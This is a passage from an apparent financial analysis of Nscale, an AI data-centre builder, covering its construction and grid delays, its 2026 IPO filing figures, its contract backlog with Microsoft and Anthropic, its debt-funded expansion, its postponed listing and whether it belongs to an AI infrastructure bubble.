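The construction schedule was tight even without the grid problem. A conventional data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, according to Computer Weekly, so one started in spring 2026 would have been ready in spring 2028 at the earliest. Nscale planned to combine a conventional building with prefabricated modules, which a manufacturer can deliver in months. The modules might have let Nscale open part of the site in early 2027, but it is much less likely that all 23,040 of Microsoft's GPUs would have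 been running by then.

Nscale's own decisions therefore probably account for about a year of the delay, and the grid for the years after that. How much blame Nscale deserves for the longer delay depends on what the network company had told it about power when Nscale promised Microsoft a date. Nscale was unlucky if it had a credible offer of power for 2027, but otherwise it was selling capacity that it had no good reason to expect on time.

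The other British locations that Nscale is considering could face the same problems, because a new site would need planning permission and a large power supply, and one without an existing grid connection would join the same queue. The BT sites are already in use, so they should be quicker to equip, but they are far too small to replace Loughton.

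## Contracts, losses and the money still to be raised

Nscale applied on 18 September 2026 to list its shares in New York. Its prospectus, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was the first detailed public account of its finances. Nscale had contracts worth $103.4 billion, but in the first half of the year its revenue was only $140.6 million and it lost $1.02 billion. It also had no firm financing for its largest contract.

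### Revenue and losses

Nscale's first-half revenue was more than 13 times the $10.4 million of a year earlier, Rijo reported in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026). Nscale attributed much of the increase to GPUs that started operating in Portugal and Norway during those months. But providing its services cost $189.6 million before depreciation of chips and buildings, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Timing may explain part of the gap, because a company opening new sites has to pay for space, power and staff before its customers start paying.

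Nscale updated the figures on 12 November. The third-quarter row in the table is the difference between its nine-month estimate and its first-half results.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $21.3m | $433.3m |
| First half of 2026 | $140.6m | $1,020.1m |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $166.9m | $671.8m |
| First nine months of 2026 | $307.5m | $1,691.9m |

Nscale earned more in the third quarter than in the first half, though its auditor, KPMG, had not reviewed the nine-month estimates, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026).

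A large part of the loss was probably non-cash, meaning that Nscale recorded a cost without paying anyone. Its operating loss for the nine months was $837.5 million, about half the net loss. The other $854 million came from outside its day-to-day operations. Little of that can be interest, because Nscale had $137.4 million of debt at the end of June. The more likely cause is its convertible securities, which investors can exchange for shares. When a company's valuation rises, those securities become more valuable, and accounting rules can require the company to book the increase as a loss. The operating loss would also include some non-cash costs, such as depreciation. So the headline loss overstates how fast Nscale was using up cash, although the operating loss was still nearly three times its revenue.

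Nscale has grown much more slowly than it had hoped. In March 2026 The Information reported that the company had forecast, in fundraising documents, revenue of $1.5 billion for 2026 and $30 billion for 2027, assuming it completed its purchase of the West Virginia site. To reach the 2026 figure, it would need about $1.2 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, seven times its third-quarter revenue.

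### What the contracts are worth

Contracted value is the total that customers have agreed to pay over the life of their contracts. Nscale counts the whole amount on the day a customer signs, even if the data centre does not exist yet, as The Next Web explained in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Revenue comes later, once Nscale has installed the chips and put them into service, so the company also reports how much of the total is "active".

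| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5bn | $38.0bn | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6bn | $103.4bn | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4bn | $105.8bn | 6.0% |

The chip count shows a similar gap. About 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs in Nscale's contracts were active at the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). The active share has since more than doubled, but 94% of the contracted value in November was for capacity that Nscale had not yet delivered.

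In August Nscale told prospective investors it had a smaller total, about $51 billion in contracts, and some reports have given a backlog of $56.4 billion. The main reason for the difference seems to be Anthropic's contract for up to $44.6 billion, signed on 25 August. Without that contract, the total at the end of August would have been $58.8 billion. The $56.4 billion figure is close to this, which suggests that it dates from before Anthropic signed or leaves out contracts already in service.

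The total was $2.4 billion higher in November than in August, even though Microsoft left Loughton in October. Either new contracts more than made up for Loughton, or Nscale had not been counting it.

### Two customers

Microsoft's contracts are worth up to about $43.8 billion, with payments running to December 2033. In August, Microsoft and Anthropic together accounted for about 85% of the total contract value, and other customers accounted for the remaining $15 billion or so.

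Nscale's largest customer supplied 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025. But Anthropic's capacity will not begin to open until late 2027, so this lower concentration is a poor guide to where most of Nscale's future revenue is expected to come from.

Nscale benefits from having two very large customers. It describes its contracts as take-or-pay, meaning customers must pay for the capacity even if they don't use it. Lenders would also much rather rely on Microsoft's promise to pay than on promises from hundreds of start-ups. But either customer can seriously damage Nscale by leaving, and both have the bargaining power to demand strict terms.

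Preliminary agreements can fall through. Microsoft withdrew from its letter of intent for Monarch during the summer, The Next Web reported. Google also declined the same capacity, which Anthropic later took, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026).

Figure AI, a smaller customer that develops humanoid robots, committed in August to renting up to 100,000 GPUs. Deutscher reported in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (2026) that Nscale is taking a stake in Figure AI as part of the deal. If Figure AI needs investors' money to pay its rent, Nscale could be helping to fund its own revenue.

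### How a delay can break the chain

Nscale pays for chips and construction by borrowing against a signed customer contract. The rent that repays the lenders starts only when Nscale delivers the capacity.

The method has worked for some projects. On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion in loan facilities, with up to $1.85 billion for its site in Ward County, Texas, and up to $1.2 billion for Madison, North Carolina. Both are delayed-draw loans, so Nscale can take the money in stages. Rating agencies judged both loans investment grade, which is unusual for a young company with Nscale's losses. The lenders were probably relying more on the tenants' ability to pay than on Nscale's finances.

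As Nscale draws on such loans, its debt rises before the matching revenue comes in. Its debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion at the end of September 2026, with nearly all of the increase in the third quarter. It held $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September.

When a building is late, Nscale owes interest on any money it has borrowed while the customer pays nothing. Its contracts also set delivery milestones, with penalties for missing them. Take-or-pay terms protect Nscale if a customer no longer wants the chips, but not if Nscale fails to deliver on time. Nscale is already in this position at the site it is developing in Norway for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The site is late, and its problems have included leaks in the cooling system.

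The risk is greatest with Anthropic, whose contract covers about 460 MW at Monarch. In September, Nscale disclosed that it had no binding financing commitments for the work. Its November filing shows that the campus needs at least $30 billion more, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. In the filing, Nscale warned investors, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth."

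Anthropic can end part of the agreement if Nscale misses a stated delivery deadline, EconoTimes reported, citing the September prospectus. A December report on Eastmoney described a risk that the contract could end if either the funding or the schedule fell short. The two reports differ on whether a lack of money is enough by itself, but the practical difference may be small, because Nscale will miss the deadline if it cannot pay for the building.

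By a rough calculation, the contract would leave Nscale little money after repaying its debt. If Nscale borrowed the full $30 billion at 7% a year and repaid the principal in five equal annual instalments, it would pay $6.3 billion in interest. (The actual terms could be quite different, and Nscale would probably raise some of the money from shareholders.) Even if Anthropic paid the full $44.6 billion, Nscale would have about $8.3 billion left after loan repayments and interest to cover electricity, staff, maintenance and profit over the life of the contract. Nscale would still own the buildings and the power plant afterwards, which is a considerable benefit.

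A delay would quickly reduce that margin. Once Nscale had borrowed and spent the whole $30 billion, each month without rent would cost it about $175 million in interest, more than its revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

### The postponed listing

Nscale hoped the listing would value it at about $35 billion, roughly 2.4 times its valuation in March. Deutscher cited a Bloomberg report that Nscale was seeking to raise up to $3 billion by selling shares, about a tenth of what Monarch still needs. The new equity could also have helped Nscale borrow more, because lenders usually want shareholders to bear the first losses on a project.

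Nscale's listing plan began to slip in the autumn. After Microsoft left Loughton, Wheatley warned in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026) that the loss could affect the offering. On 10 November The Telegraph reported that executives were considering a delay until the following year, though Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify this. By early December Nscale had postponed the listing to 2027, most likely to March, according to Eastmoney. The reported reasons were unsteady investor confidence in AI infrastructure and obstacles at Nscale's British and Norwegian sites.

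Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, told staff in November that the company would pause hiring for the coming months, except for key posts, and cut non-essential spending, the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) reported. Nscale had grown from about 300 employees to 1,100 since the start of the year. The pause mainly affected back-office jobs and did not cover data centre construction, so it looks more like preparation for public investors than a retreat from building.

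Asked about the delay, Payne says Nscale has enough capital to stay private. That is believable for the projects it has already financed. Nscale had $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September and access to the loans for Texas and North Carolina, and it expected another $1 billion from Nvidia in November. But the cash and Nvidia's money together would cover only about 15% of Monarch's $30 billion, even if Nscale spent nothing on its other sites. Nscale can do without a listing if private investors and lenders provide the rest, but as of early December it had not announced that they would.

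### Whether Nscale is part of a bubble

Some investors believe that AI companies are building far more computing capacity than anyone will profitably use. This argument is easy to make against Nscale because the company depends on debt, one supplier and a few customers. The Information called it a "puny, relatively new entrant" among neoclouds.

Critics are especially suspicious of Nvidia's role because some of the money it invests in Nscale comes back to it through chip sales. Dina reported that Nvidia committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September, twice the amount first disclosed. If the listing goes ahead, Nvidia will also hold a special class of non-voting shares.

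Nvidia's circular investment is small compared with the purchases, however. The whole Monarch campus, planned at about 1.35 GW, would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to The Next Web. Nvidia's $2 billion is about 4% of that chip bill, so Nscale must find nearly all the money elsewhere. The investment probably matters more as a signal to other investors and as capital that reassures lenders.

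That support could weaken. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed its November update. Dina cited a report in The Information that investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals. The Information said that deals by Nscale and Firmus, another data centre company, depend on Nvidia keeping up its pace of investment. Nscale has also warned that Nvidia has no obligation to give it "priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products".

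Chips make up about two thirds of Monarch's expected cost, and they lose value much faster than buildings or power lines. Nvidia brings out a new generation every year or two, and customers will then pay less for the old one. Long contracts at fixed prices protect Nscale from this while they last. But if a customer cancelled because of a delay, Nscale would have to rent its already ageing chips to someone else at the market rate.

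Trouble at two of Nscale's peers suggests that investors had become warier of the whole industry. CoreWeave's shares fell in October 2026, and Firmus cancelled its own listing. That wariness would make it more expensive for Nscale to raise money, even if it met every deadline.

The signed contracts are the best evidence against the bubble argument. Microsoft and Anthropic have agreed to pay Nscale up to $88.4 billion between them, and Aker, Nscale's largest shareholder, confirmed the larger contract in a regulatory notice, according to Data Centre Review. Anthropic has reportedly discussed a second deal with Nscale. Anthropic has also signed for $50 billion of capacity with Fluidstack, another data centre company, and $45 billion with SpaceX, so it clearly needs far more computing than one campus can supply. However, those deals also give Anthropic alternatives if Nscale is late.

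In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier. This shows that companies are still spending heavily on AI chips, but not that the spending will be profitable, because Nvidia records the revenue from a chip whether or not the buyer makes money from it.

Nscale could therefore fail even if demand for computing is real. It would be enough for lenders to ask for too high a return on Monarch, or for construction to run past Anthropic's deadline. To succeed, Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion at a cost the rent can cover, deliver on time, and keep customers that can still pay several years from now. A binding loan for Monarch before the planned listing in March would be the clearest early sign that lenders think it can do this.
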